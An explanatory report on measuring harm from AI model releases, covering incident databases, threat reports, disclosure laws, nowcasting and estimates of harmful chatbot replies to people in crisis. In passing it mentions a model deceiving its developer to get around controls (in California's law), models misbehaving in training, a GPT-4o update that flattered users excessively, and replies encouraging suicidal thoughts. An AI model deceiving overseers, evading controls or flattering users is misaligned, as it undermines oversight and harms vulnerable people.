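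Most of these problems would shrink if hosts published more of what they already record. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines how much they publish. The non-profit reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations and assessed progress on four practices: sharing information on use, supporting research into effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. According to Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, the 13 include OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Stability AI. The list does not include Midjourney or xAI, which makes Grok.

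The leading companies had made significant progress on sharing usage information. The published summary rates the other companies' progress as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. On incidents and violations, the leaders had made moderate progress and the others limited progress. The review concludes that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. For example, companies report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. The review also finds that guidance on reporting the effects of open models is hard to put into practice, which reduces reporting.

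*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies out of 100, reports less encouraging results. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and use and impact after release were among the areas where companies disclosed least. The fall may be partly because the researchers made the test harder by adding questions, and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Both reviews could be right if a few companies have become more open about use while the average company has not.

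### Choosing a measure of exposure

The best measure of exposure is often in a company's private logs, so the table also gives a public substitute where a reasonable one exists.

| Harm | Best available measure of exposure | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice or emotional dependence among adults | Conversations on the subject, from the host's logs | The AI classifier puts conversations in the wrong category |
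| The same harms among under-18s | Surveys of young people | Respondents forget or hide their use and rarely know the version |
| Sexual images from a hosted model | Images generated, from the host's logs; otherwise visits to the site | Most visits have nothing to do with such images |
| Sexual images from an open-weight model | Downloads of the model and its derivatives | One copy can produce any number of images |
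| Automated phishing and fraud | Requests through programming interfaces, from the host's logs; otherwise OpenRouter tokens | Ordinary marketing looks similar, and privately run models are missing |
| Attacks on software | Coding-agent sessions that involve security work, from the host's logs | Defenders and attackers make many of the same requests |
| Accidents caused by agents | Actions taken, from the host's logs; otherwise downloads of agent tools | An installation is not an action, and it doesn't identify the model |
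| Disinformation | Views of AI-made posts, from social media companies | Nobody counts the posts that pass as human |

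## What incident databases and misuse reports record

An investigator also needs a count of harmful events to turn exposure into a rate of harm. Most public counts start from news stories, which editors or software turn into database entries. Companies that host models can often tell exactly which model an offender used, but they publish only a small part of what they find.

### From a news story to an entry

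In the earlier example of the fraudster whose fake invoice fooled a bookkeeper, someone submits the local newspaper's article to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and an editor reviews it. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to check that the article describes a specific event, that somebody suffered harm or nearly did, that an AI system helped cause the harm, and that the evidence is adequate. Editors don't need to know the exact model, so the fraud would qualify if the article gave good grounds for saying that AI had written the invoice.

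If the fraud already has an entry, the editor adds the article to it, along with any later lawsuit or official finding. A second fraud with the same system, similar causes and similar harm can count as a "variant" of the first. A campaign with hundreds of victims can be a single entry, although one victim's well-documented case may also get its own. The total number of entries therefore depends partly on what editors count as one event.

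Each entry has separate fields for the system's developer, its deployer (whoever used or operated it), the people harmed and the systems involved. Here the deployer would be "scammers", and the developer field would stay empty or contain a general class such as "large language model developers". Editors cannot list OpenAI as the developer just because ChatGPT is popular. This rule makes the recorded developer names more reliable, but it leaves many entries of little use for studying a particular release.

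Editors give an entry the date of the harmful event if they can. Otherwise they may use the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort, of an article about the harm. An analyst who treats all these dates as event dates will overestimate some lags between release and harm.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a mostly automated process for finding and classifying incidents in the news. Event Registry, a news service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 groups a day concern AI. GPT-4o mini discards the ones that seem irrelevant, and GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. An event first sorted as an incident therefore becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified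 as hazards.

Another model, o3-mini, writes a summary from three of the articles and fills in details such as the type of harm, its severity and the country. The OECD's list of these details doesn't include the developer. To catch duplicates, software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini checks whether the new entry belongs with any of them.

The monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be counted as separate events. If the fraudster went on trial in November, editors at the AI Incident Database would add the story to the existing entry, while the monitor might count a second incident. A lawsuit over an old harm could then look like a new harm from a model released the week before the lawsuit.

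The third collection, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, uses entries from the AI Incident Database. A language model classifies each entry by cause, type of harm, severity and risk level under the EU AI Act. The tracker is useful for studying the mix of harms, but it doesn't provide independent evidence for a rise that also appears in the database.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

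The OECD's monitor labels an event a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't. The AI Incident Database splits these hazards into near misses and "issues". It records a near miss as an incident if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, Atherton and McGregor would include a robot that moved dangerously until a worker cut the power, but usually not one that detected the problem and shut itself down. An issue is a weakness that nobody has yet exploited, and editors record it separately from incidents.

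The difference matters most around a launch. The news in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find thousands of serious software flaws described a danger, and the monitor's software could well have labelled it a hazard. Editors at the AI Incident Database would probably have filed it as an issue. An analyst who counts the OECD's incidents and hazards together may therefore find a surge of reports after a release, most of them warnings about the model.

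### The annual counts and the changing mix of harms

The most widely quoted figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses the AI Incident Database. It gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The annual total was below 100 until 2022. The OECD's monitor averaged 326 incidents a month over six months and recorded 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database had in all of 2025.

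Both series are rising steeply, but their past figures are still subject to change. Stanford HAI warns that the database's totals for past years keep changing as editors add old cases and merge duplicates. The median reporting delay is about four months, so a total compiled soon after the year ends is probably too low. The OECD switched its monitor from older machine-learning methods to language models in November 2024 and is still reclassifying the earlier entries, so a jump in the figures around that date could come from the new method. The OECD's description of the monitor puts its output at about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

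The types of harm have changed too. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that people caused intentionally. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of all reported incidents. The share due to a system's lack of capability or robustness fell.

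The number of failures of a given type can rise even as their share of incidents falls. If they made up 20% of the 233 incidents in 2024 and 15% of the 362 in 2025, their number would have risen from about 47 to 54.

Using the MIT tool, Booth (2026) found in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while those about people's interactions with chatbots, including apparent delusions, rose. One of the MIT project's pages reports that the share of false or misleading information has risen every year since 2022, which is hard to reconcile with Booth's figures. The MIT researchers say the classifier agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but they advise treating its trends as indicative. The growth in fraud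 and deepfakes is large enough that it would remain even if the classifier had mislabeled many reports, but the smaller changes might not.

### Why news favours some harms

To report an incident, a journalist needs a source such as a victim who will talk, a court document or a screenshot. In July 2025, after an update loosened its safety filters, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the social network X. The incident was easy to record because many users saw it and shared screenshots within hours, and the chatbot's maker was well known.

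Stanford HAI's examples of AI incidents include fake websites that copied the American store chain Joann after its bankruptcy in January 2025. Shoppers paid for goods that never arrived, and many later found that criminals had their card details. Security experts said AI tools had made such copies much easier to produce, but no tool is named in the account. Many of the shoppers may not have known that AI had any part in it.

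Incidents are also more likely to be recorded when they involve someone famous. The same list includes scammers who used deepfakes of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to convince fans, mostly older women, that they were in a relationship with him. His public complaint drew attention to a wave of these scams. Without it, the victims' individual losses would probably never have reached an international database.

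Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that their database probably over-represents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. It is likely to under-represent harm inside private organisations or in routine official decisions. The OECD's monitor covers more languages but still depends on the press. Its first filter might exclude an AI-assisted fraud that a newspaper describes only as fraud.

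The number of people doing the work also limits what incident databases record. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the AI Incident Database held in March 2025. A handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, and the most active were current or former editors. If one of them takes a particular interest in deepfakes, or takes time off, the count can change even when the number of actual incidents does not. Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

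The databases are still useful despite these biases, because a documented case shows that a harm can happen, and often how. The biases undermine comparisons over time the most, particularly around a major release.

### Threat reports and complaints

A threat report is a host's account of misuse it found on its own service. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted a large cyberattack that used its coding tool, Claude Code. The main advantage of these reports over news stories is that the host can tell from its logs which account sent the requests and which model answered them.

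*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways that hosts find misuse. Automatic filters screen requests and answers as they happen. Slower, more thorough software examines the conversations that the filters flag, and other programs periodically review the logs. These methods still miss some incidents. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38% of incidents.

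A threat report can't cover misuse that the host failed to notice, or anything people did with an open-weight model on their own machines. The host also sees only part of the misuse it does notice. For example, it may know that someone asked for 500 fake invoices, but not how many bookkeepers paid them.

Companies decide which cases to publish, so the number of published cases is a poor measure of misuse. The number may rise because a company hired more investigators or improved its filters, and the company may well do both when it launches a more capable model. The count would be more useful if the company also published how many accounts it had examined and how. Even then, a fall could mean that offenders had moved to a competitor.

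User complaints could fill some of the gaps, particularly for bad advice and other failures that no filter flags as misuse. Hosts receive these complaints and bug reports directly, but outsiders rarely see them. When a case becomes public, the company seldom adds to the record. Richards and colleagues found a formal response for only 48 of the 962 incidents they studied.

### Stock-market filings

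Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about important events, so their filings might contain some of the missing incidents. To test this, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, took 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database dated between 2019 and 2026 and matched 307 of them to 21 listed companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and event-driven filings from the 12 months after each incident.

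| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that type of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often barely relevant, matching both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. For instance, a filing might contain a general warning about chatbots but nothing about the kind of injury that one had allegedly caused.

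The few disclosures mostly followed large losses or legal trouble. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for winding down its algorithm-driven home-buying business, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI led to a specific disclosure.

A careless search is unlikely to explain the result. For 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents, the researchers read all the relevant filings instead of relying on keywords, and found no disclosures they had missed. A second person disagreed with all three classifications in the legal-consequence group, but reclassifying them would leave the number of substantive disclosures between five and seven. The overall share is close to the 1.7% that Allmendinger and colleagues found in a larger collection.

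Companies did not necessarily break the law in the other 300 cases, because securities law concerns information that matters to a reasonable investor. A harmful chatbot reply may be terrible for one family without affecting the finances of Alphabet or Meta, which together account for over half of the sample. The study also left out 243 incidents that involved private companies. For research on model releases, filings are useful mainly for finding the date and cost of the occasional very expensive failure.

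### Does liability stop companies from keeping records?

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, has a different explanation for the shortage of company records. McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a careful internal account of how a product hurt someone is what that person's lawyer would want to find, so the companies that understand a failure best have a strong reason not to write it down. McGregor cites a March 2026 jury verdict against Meta and Google in a trial about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Companies instead collect complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

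The filings study fits this argument but gives it little support, because companies would also leave out incidents too small to interest investors. It also measures what companies publish, whereas McGregor's argument is about what they write down in the first place.

If fear of lawsuits is the main obstacle to disclosure, companies are likely to be more open about crimes by outsiders than about injuries to their own customers. Threat reports fit that pattern. The six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 mostly fit it too, because they involved models misbehaving in training and internal use, with few obvious plaintiffs.

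Other evidence fits less well. Richards and colleagues found tentative signs that companies respond more fully when the victim is an organisation than when it is an individual user. Organisations can usually better afford to sue, so if fear of lawsuits were the only factor, companies would respond less fully to them. Some businesses also evidently count their incidents. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. However, the survey took place before the March verdict, and organisations that use AI may face different legal risks from those that develop it.

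Liability probably makes companies more guarded about harm to their users, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the gap it explains. A better test would be a law that barred plaintiffs from using incident reports in court. If companies covered by that law began to record many more incidents than similar companies elsewhere, McGregor's explanation would look much stronger.

McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's legal risk. This might well make products safer, but it would give outside researchers no additional data.

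### Mandatory reports

Laws can require companies to report incidents they would rather keep private. The EU and California deadlines below come from Sidhu and colleagues, and the New York deadlines come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies responsible for high-risk AI systems | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
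| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced foundation models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours |

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Starting in 2028, it will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

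California's definition covers four kinds of event. Two involve death or injury, either after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights or after the developer loses control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if no harm results. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. An earlier version of New York's law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, before legislators adopted California's definition.

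Few of the harms in the public databases would have to be reported under these laws. The invoice fraud would almost certainly not trigger a report under any of the first three. A suicide after conversations with a chatbot seems to fall outside California's four categories, although a death can trigger a report in the EU if the law covers the system. The new reports will therefore be most informative about rare, severe events and will do little to improve counts of scams or sexual deepfakes.

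For incidents that qualify, the European Commission's draft form would be unusually useful for studying releases because it would record the start, end and detection dates separately, along with the product's software version. News-based databases often give only an approximate date. But the reports go to authorities, not to the public. In California, for example, they go to the Office of Emergency Services. McGregor points out that governments don't yet have the infrastructure to analyse and distribute such data on a large scale.

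Matias and Zhang criticise the RAISE Act for deciding which models to cover by the money and computing power used to train them. A model that was cheap to train can still do considerable damage if somebody gives it control of a computer. They add that the act gives some companies a reason to avoid finding or reporting incidents. They recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strict rules on conflicts of interest.

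The United States has no general federal requirement to report AI incidents. In December 2025 the non-profit Future Society called for a national incident database. Several research groups had also backed the idea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define terms such as "hazard", "misuse" and "safety incident" and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary reports. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

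## From incident counts to harm per use

Turning a count of reported incidents into a rate, such as frauds per million requests, requires several corrections. Abraham and colleagues adapt these corrections from disease surveillance. They estimate how many recent incidents have not yet been recorded, divide the adjusted count by exposure, and then try to remove the effect of media attention.

### Correcting for late reports

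Nowcasting means estimating the present from incomplete data. Suppose that by the end of September a database lists 12 voice-cloning frauds from July. If 40% of such frauds usually reach the database within two months, July's eventual total is probably about 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30. Comparing the uncorrected 12 with a complete count of 25 for March would wrongly suggest that frauds had fallen, when they had probably risen.

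Abraham and colleagues found the right percentages by fitting a curve to the delays between past events and their reports. For self-driving cars, the fitted curve has a median of about 17 days, but some very late reports raise the actual mean to 170 days. They corrected only the latest six months, although by their curve nearly a fifth of incidents are reported later than that.

Nowcasting can't correct a month with no recorded incidents, because zero divided by any percentage is still zero, and 57% of the months in the self-driving data are empty. It also relies on reporting delays staying the same. After a major release, journalists may look harder for stories and publish them sooner. If this meant that 80% of July's frauds had appeared by September, the true total would be 15, and the estimate of 30 would falsely indicate a surge.

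### Dividing by use and allowing for publicity

Calculating harm per use requires a measure of exposure that covers the same activity as the incidents. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the AI Incident Database recorded 39 self-driving incidents, and companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California. Dividing the two gives 1.67 incidents per million miles, but this rate is too high because some of the 39 incidents happened outside California. It would also rise as companies expanded into other states, even if their cars were as safe as before.

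Publicity is harder to account for. Abraham and colleagues measured attention by Google searches and estimated how much incidents rise with it. In their deepfake data, a one-standard-deviation increase in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect (p = 0.121). They did not adjust for attention in the self-driving car data because they judged that bursts of coverage pass quickly.

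The adjustment can also remove too much. People search for "deepfake" partly because deepfakes have just hurt someone, so subtracting everything that correlates with search volume will also subtract some real harm.

The last step is to state the uncertainty. With only 39 incidents, chance variation alone gives a range of roughly 1.2 to 2.3 incidents per million miles, not counting errors from missing reports or mismatched miles.

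### A check against California's crash records

For most AI harms, nobody can check a rate based on news reports against a fuller record. Self-driving cars are an exception because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days, and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues had 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, going back to July 2014, and compared those from January 2019 to February 2025 with the mandatory reports. (They give the length of this shorter period as 85 months, although the dates span 74.)

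The database listed at most four incidents in a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were also only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Late reporting doesn't explain the weak correlation. Shifting the database's news-based counts by two months gave the best match, but the correlation was still only 0.199 and not statistically significant.

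The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", separately for each record, based on the level and recent trend of incidents. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062.

Some of that disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 46 of the months. Those months fell in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, which never applied to California's record. But the phases matched in only 13 of the other 39 months.

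The clearest failure concerns Cruise, which suspended its driverless cars in October 2023 after one of them struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the California record dropped from six to eight a month to almost none. In the news-based record, incidents rose slightly in the six months after the suspension. The researchers attribute this rise to heavier coverage. An analyst with only the news reports could have concluded that the suspension had no effect, or even made matters worse.

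The news-based rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, and Abraham and colleagues suggest that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, explains the number of incidents. That is plausible, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are also compatible with no improvement in safety per mile. If the true rate had stayed constant, data this noisy would show a slope at least that steep about 27% of the time.

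In the conference version of the paper, Abraham and colleagues conclude that such methods should structure expert judgment, not replace it. They read the incident reports and identified Waymo's first crash in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023 as turning points. This is only limited evidence for expert judgment, because the researchers read the reports themselves and also had the California data. A fairer test would use experts who had not seen that data. The turning points also mark changes in how much companies were driving, not how safely.

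Better crash data support a firmer conclusion. Mengesha and colleagues used mandatory federal reports, which recorded 537 crashes involving self-driving cars in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that mileage grew from 57 million to 187 million, so the crash rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The 2025 mileage is the least certain figure, because they extrapolated it from Waymo's announcements and a guess at Waymo's share of all autonomous driving, the average of 49% and 68%. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 using only the lower share and about 7.5 using only the higher one. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the improvement is probably real.

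### Asking a narrower question

Chatbots have no equivalent of miles driven, and a single rate for "AI harm" would mix bad medical advice with fake invoices. Mengesha and colleagues therefore start with a monitoring question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For invoice fraud, the question might be "Among US companies that receive an AI-written fake invoice, how many pay it each year?"

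The analyst then estimates exposure and harm for two periods. Official records are the best source, followed by a combination of partial sources, and then experts' estimates. If the top of the experts' plausible range is more than a hundred times the bottom, the analyst should decline to answer. Otherwise, the analyst uses the trends in exposure and harm to assign the harm to one of four trajectories.

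| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per use | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Investigate urgently |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue with what is working |

"Mitigating" sounds more reassuring than it should, because total harm can still be growing, as it was in the invented chatbot example.

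The method often gives no answer for deliberate misuse. US complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. But nobody knows how many people scammers approached with a deepfake in either year, so Mengesha and colleagues left deepfake investment scams unclassified.

### Rebuilding the self-harm estimate

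The main monitoring question for Mengesha and colleagues is how many US conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm involve a chatbot encouraging those thoughts or not discouraging them. No company publishes that number, so they estimated it in three steps.

1. **Users.** ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, roughly 18% of them in the United States. Scaling up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots gives 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.
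2. **Relevant conversations.** According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every chatbot, this comes to about 51,000 conversations a week at the start and 365,000 at the end, or 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. **Harmful responses.** From OpenAI's tests of successive models, the researchers took the share of undesired responses to be about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update to it.

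The table splits 2025 into the periods covered by each percentage. The split is approximate and assumes steady growth in the number of users through the year.

| Period | Relevant conversations | Undesired responses | Harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
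| October–December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| All of 2025 | 12 million | 33% | 4 million |

Harm per conversation therefore fell from 60% to 33%, but no single month had a rate of 33%. On these figures, harmful conversations peaked at about 650,000 in July 2025 and dropped to about 130,000 in December, close to the level of January 2024. Comparing whole years hides this rise and steep fall and shows only a steady increase. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such reversals within a period.

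The researchers assigned a lower percentage to each new version before they calculated the totals. The drop begins in the month of GPT-5's release, but it would be circular to conclude from this that GPT-5 caused it.

Errors in the number of users have little effect on the rate of harm per conversation. If the true share of users in crisis were 0.3% instead of 0.15%, conversations and harm would both double and the rate would stay the same. The fall to 33% depends almost entirely on the 60%, 20% and 8% figures.

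### How much did the answers improve?

All three percentages are probably too high for ordinary use. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, and warns that the error rates don't represent normal traffic. A response also counted as undesired if it fell short of any part of OpenAI's guidelines, even if the failure was much less serious than encouraging suicide. The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably overestimates, perhaps large ones.

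The fall could still be about right if ordinary answers improved in proportion to answers in the hard cases. Several other measurements are relevant. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results from separate tests for content that the company's policies prohibit. OpenAI also had clinicians compare the October version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm.

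The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 120 prompts and got more harmful answers from GPT-5 (63) than from GPT-4o (52), as Booth (2025) reported in *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show*. The prompts also covered eating disorders and drug use, according to Quinn in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. The group published its results less than two weeks after the October update, so it probably tested the August version of GPT-5.

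| Comparison | Measurement | Undesired or harmful answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to October GPT-5 | Assumed by Mengesha and colleagues | 60% to 8% | −87% |
| GPT-4o to October GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings for OpenAI | Not given | −52% |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5, probably August | Campaign group's 120 prompts | 43% to 53% | +21% |
| August to October GPT-5 | OpenAI's automated test on hard cases | 23% to 9% | −61% |
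| August to October GPT-5 | OpenAI's estimate from real traffic | Not given | −65% |
| August to October GPT-5 | Prohibited content, self-harm intent | 12.6% to 6.7% | −47% |
| August to October GPT-5 | Prohibited content, self-harm instructions | 19.5% to 11.0% | −44% |

The October update probably made ChatGPT safer. All four measurements support this, including the one from real traffic, although they all come from OpenAI.

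The evidence for the larger improvement since GPT-4o is much weaker. The clinicians found a 52% reduction, whereas the estimate requires 87%, and they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The campaign group's difference of 11 answers could be due to chance, but it closely fits the other results. If the October version produced 52% fewer bad answers than GPT-4o and 61% fewer than the August version, then the August version produced about 23% more than GPT-4o. The match may be a coincidence because these tests used different conversations and graders, but the August release may have made answers about self-harm worse before the October update improved them.

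Using the clinicians' result raises the estimate. If GPT-4o's rate was 60%, the August version's was 74% and the October version's was 29%, harmful conversations in 2025 would total about 6.3 million instead of 4 million. Harm per conversation would fall only from 60% to about 51%.

### How certain is "Mitigating"?

Mengesha and colleagues give "Mitigating" a probability of 58.6%, "Escalating" 9.8% and "Unclassifiable" 31.6%. To get these figures, they let each year's harm range from half to double their estimate, and each year's conversations from two-thirds to one and a half times their estimate. They then drew random values from those ranges many times and classified each result.

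With these ranges, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. To make the result more cautious, the researchers classify only the difference between these two shares, just under 69%, and divide it between "Mitigating" and "Escalating" in proportion to the shares. The resulting 58.6% for "Mitigating" is therefore better read as a cautious score than as the chance that harm per conversation fell.

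A more serious problem than the adjustment is that the calculation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, even though it derives harm from exposure. This exaggerates one source of uncertainty, because a mistake in the number of users would largely cancel out when harm is divided by exposure. But random draws around the estimates can't show whether OpenAI's hard cases were a poor guide to real conversations.

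The classification could be wrong for several reasons:

- **Other chatbots may not have improved.** ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to 60% over the two years. If its competitors' rate had stayed at 60%, the average for 2025 would be about 44% instead of 33%. Anthropic tests Claude's answers about suicide and self-harm too, but without the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives in the app. Its results can't simply replace OpenAI's percentages.
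- **Earlier models may have been safer than GPT-4o.** The researchers had no figures for the models that ChatGPT used before May 2024. If those models were good enough to bring the 2024 average below 51%, and the clinicians' result is right, harm per conversation rose and the correct label is "Escalating".
- **GPT-4o may have become worse.** The estimate keeps its rate at 60% through July 2025 and makes no allowance for the April update that made it flatter users excessively.
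- **Conversations may have become longer.** OpenAI has said that it is strengthening its safeguards so that they remain reliable in long conversations. Some people who died by suicide had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, and a test of short conversations would miss much of that risk.

None of these alone shows that harm per conversation rose, and a modest fall still seems more likely than not. A fall by nearly half is much less certain. OpenAI could settle much of the question for ChatGPT by publishing the share of undesired responses in a random sample of real conversations for each version.

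### A ratio for insurers

Insurers would like a measure of harm per use for AI as a whole, like road deaths per mile. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, analysts at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company try to approximate one by comparing an incident index with a usage index, each set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, ChatGPT messages, tokens, and business spending on programming interfaces, with the spending counted twice.

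By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. The ratio of incidents to usage had therefore fallen by about 80%, to 19.6% of its 2023 level. Recalculating the ratio without each data series in turn gave results from 11% to 31% of the 2023 level. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations that left out one or two series.

This makes it unlikely that one odd data source produced the fall, but it does little to rule out a bias that many of the sources share. Recorded incidents divided by use equals harm per use multiplied by the share of harms that get reported. If that share halved between 2023 and 2025, harm per use would really have fallen by 61%, not 80%.

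The indexes also combine very different measures. A banned account may represent a harm that the company prevented, and bans can rise because detection has improved. Reasoning models can use far more tokens to answer the same question, which makes use appear to grow faster than it did. Several series have no data for 2023, the year on which the comparison depends.

The only comparison within one company shows a much smaller improvement than the main index, which fell by an average of 56% a year. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the number of actions and reports per message fell by 12.5%. Better detection at OpenAI could explain some of the gap, as could the choice of data in the main index.

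An insurer also has to consider the size of each loss. If the average loss per incident had risen more than fivefold, expected losses per unit of use would have gone up despite the 80% fall in the ratio. Such a rise is quite possible when incidents range from a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented to a lawsuit over tens of millions of dollars in contracts that a solar company says it lost because of Google's AI search.

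The analysts call their result "directional but not definitive" and recommend that premiums reflect how much AI a customer uses. That recommendation makes sense whether or not the ratio is right, since more use creates more opportunities for harm. But the 80% figure is too uncertain to justify a discount. It also comes from three yearly data points, and companies released well over a hundred models over that period, so an insurer can't use it to judge whether switching to the latest model makes a customer safer.

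## Identifying the model behind a particular harm

To find out whether a new model is safer than an old one, an investigator has to know which one was involved in each harmful event. Often only partial information is available, such as the product's name but not the model's. Attribution can succeed at five levels.

| Level | Example | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | OpenAI | Ask the right company for its logs |
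| Product | ChatGPT | Divide the harms by that product's use |
| Model family | GPT-4o | Compare one generation of models with another |
| Version | gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Compare the harm with the date of a release or update |
| Derivative | A fine-tuned copy of Llama with a new name | Separate the original developer's work from later changes |

Claims about a release normally require knowing the model version. The name shown on screen may not identify it correctly, as when Opus 4.8 answered requests made to Fable 5.

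### Use, effect and legal responsibility

Identifying the exact version shows only that somebody used it. It doesn't show whether the harm would have been the same without it, or whether the company is legally responsible, which depends on the law as well as the facts.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The same user had ChatGPT edit status reports about such operations, and these suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. An investigator who found the account could correctly say that somebody involved in the campaign used ChatGPT, even though the campaign evidently didn't depend on it.

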